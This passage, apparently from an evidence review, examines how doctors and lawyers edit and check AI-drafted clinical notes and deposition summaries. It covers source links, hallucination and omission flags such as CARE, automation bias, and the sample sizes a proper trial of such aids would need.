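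Doctors in the Davis pilot varied widely in how much they edited. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had changed nothing in 14.9% of them. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Many of the unedited notes may have been correct. But if they were as likely as the rated drafts to contain a hallucination (11.5%), about 1.7% of all notes (14.9% × 11.5%) entered the record unedited with a hallucination in them. Hallucinations that doctors missed in edited notes would add to that.

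A New York University study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), compared physician-written and AI-generated summaries after doctors had edited them. It used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days. The patient's own physicians had written one summary of each stay, and a GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tool built into the hospital's record system had generated the other. Ten resident doctors read the records for ten minutes per patient, then had three minutes to improve each summary without knowing who had written it. Eight hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital care) compared the edited versions, and two of them judged each pair.

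| | Model's drafts | Physicians' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Ratings in which the edited version had fewer confabulations | 9.5% | 26.0% |

"Confabulations" here means hallucinations and other erroneous entries. The hospitalists saw no difference in the remaining 64.5% of ratings. When they preferred the physicians' version on this point, they usually rated it only slightly better.

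Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the model's drafts were better. But the residents removed about the same amount of text from both kinds of draft, and the clearest difference was how much they added. This suggests that the model's drafts were more complete, which the hospitalists' ratings support, but not that they were more accurate. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of error correction. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct names and doses but also turn paragraphs into lists, move text between sections and cut repetition.

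Nobody counted the confabulations before editing, so the residents may have overlooked more of them in the model's drafts, or those drafts may have contained more to begin with. The hospitalists had only ten minutes with each record, so they probably missed some too. The older models' input limits also forced the tool to summarise summaries, an unusual weakness that often put events in the wrong order. Epic Systems, which makes the tool, employs at least one of the researchers. Epic and the hospital have since added citations from each fact to the clinical notes, but the study tested the tool without them. Repeating the study with citations switched on for half the drafts would be a good test of source links.

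### Links to the source

The heart-failure pilot in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* gave physicians summaries with references, but it did not test the references themselves. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had the record for every patient and a summary written by GPT-4o for half of them.

The physicians took an average of 9.5 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.3 minutes without it. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with it and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions finished faster (rank correlation −0.62). But they chose when to use it, and an easy case could lead them both to use it more and to finish faster. The analysis adjusted for the physician and case order, but not for the patient.

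When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, without opening the record. Their accuracy on those questions was 88.0%, so relying on the summary did no obvious harm. They were least likely to rely on it alone for questions such as whether a patient had any reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, a group of heart drugs. The summary was the only source for 27.6% of answers to that question, compared with 82.7% for questions about heart procedures. The researchers suggest that it is easier to confirm a fact in a summary than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the record.

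A list of references at the foot of the summary gave the type and date of each source note. Physicians liked having the references, but some wanted to see them by hovering over a claim instead of scrolling down. The study did not count the errors in the summaries or how many the physicians caught, and it included no summaries without references for comparison, so it can't show whether links help people find unsupported claims.

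*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that combines source links with warnings. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and its transcript can be hundreds of pages long. A language model lists the key facts in the transcript with their page and line numbers. The program then compares this list with the summary, showing which facts are missing and highlighting claims with weak or inaccurate citations. Clicking a citation opens the passage in the transcript. A second screen uses colours to show which facts two competing summaries share.

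One summary in their demonstration stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony contained the amount but did not mention life insurance. The program marked the citation "insufficient" but also "accurate" and "covered". A hurried lawyer could easily take "accurate" and "covered" as approval.

Farzi and colleagues loaded the prototype with nine public transcripts but report no test with lawyers, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone find more errors or work faster. Lewis works at the legal software company Nextpoint, which funded the research. The paper cites an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. More trust and less editing would be welcome if the summaries were accurate, but could leave more errors in place if they were not.

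### Flags on doubtful claims

The most direct test of flags comes from Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Their tool puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support and blue flags on important source sentences that the summary may have left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed and edited 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays. A randomly chosen 37 of the summaries had flags, and the other 38 had none. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for hallucinations and omissions.

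| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Omissions that the clinicians marked themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions marked by the clinicians or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The flags may not be the reason for the encouraging result in the first row. In the reviews with flags, the clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that had a flag and 58% of those that didn't. If these figures cover the same sentences as the overall 56%, fewer than half of the hallucinated sentences had a flag. The clinicians used an early version of the tool, so a better detector might have made more difference.

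The paper's main result is that omission coverage rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this measure counts an omission as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). An automatic check of 70 edited summaries found that editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 points both with and without flags, so there is no sign that flags led clinicians to add more of the missing content to the finished summaries.

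False alarms may be one reason, since only 17.7% of CARE's omission flags matched the reference labels. Only 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks matched them, which suggests that people and GPT-5 disagree about what a summary needs. In another test, *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 suggested omissions and agreed that 28.4% were clinically meaningful.

The three clinicians also worked very differently from one another. Without flags, one found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%. One rewrote most summaries from scratch and so paid less attention to the flags.

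### When the checker finds nothing

A warning can draw attention to one claim and away from the rest. People also tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

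Those radiologists were reading images, not checking summaries. The review notes that the studies it found had not directly tested whether the fluent text of generative models makes the bias worse. A label such as "checked" could have a similar effect, but none of the studies here compared the same summaries with and without one. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that a model's reasons and highlighted passages could sway people deciding whether a summary contained hallucinations, which helps when the model is right but misleads them when it is wrong.

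Reassuring reviewers that nothing is missing would be especially risky. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave LLM judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Depending on their design, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Making the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one worked better, but the two versions of this method flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

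A simple calculation shows when over-reliance cancels the benefit of flags. Let *r* be the detector's recall, *v* the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects, and *u* the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still corrects. The share of all errors corrected is then

*r* × *v* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all errors without flags, roughly as in the CARE study, and 80% of the flagged errors with flags. The 80% figure is invented.

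| Unflagged errors still corrected | All errors corrected, recall 80% | All errors corrected, recall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 74% | 62% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 10% | 66% | 38% |

If a detector is good, its flags help even when the reviewer almost stops checking unflagged text. If it flags only 40% of errors, the flags stop helping when the reviewer corrects just 30% of the unflagged errors, and they do harm below that rate. For omissions, current detectors are closer to this weaker detector.

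### What a trial would have to measure

A trial of warnings and source links should mainly measure how many unsupported claims and omissions remain in the signed document. Editing time, reviewers' trust and the number of warnings shown can't replace that count. The trial could randomly assign reviewers to check the same drafts with no aid, source links, warnings or both. People with the full source, enough time and no knowledge of the group assignments would then count the errors in the signed versions.

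Researchers testing warnings and source links should plant errors in some drafts, so that they know exactly what the reviewers missed. Other drafts should contain only the model's natural errors, and some should have no errors. Reviewers should have no more time than they get at work.

The software should record which links reviewers open and how they respond to each flag. The CARE study did not do this, and hospitals can't assume that existing systems do. According to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, there are no established standards for audit trails of how clinical notes are generated.

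Such a trial would have to be larger than the studies so far. If a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of signed notes contains an unsupported claim without the aid and *p*<sub>2</sub> with it, the number of notes needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

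Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200 notes per group, and detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 430. A study would need more if each reviewer signed many notes, because one person's notes tend to share the same strengths and weaknesses. Bedi and colleagues had 37 reviews with flags and 38 without, all from the same three people.
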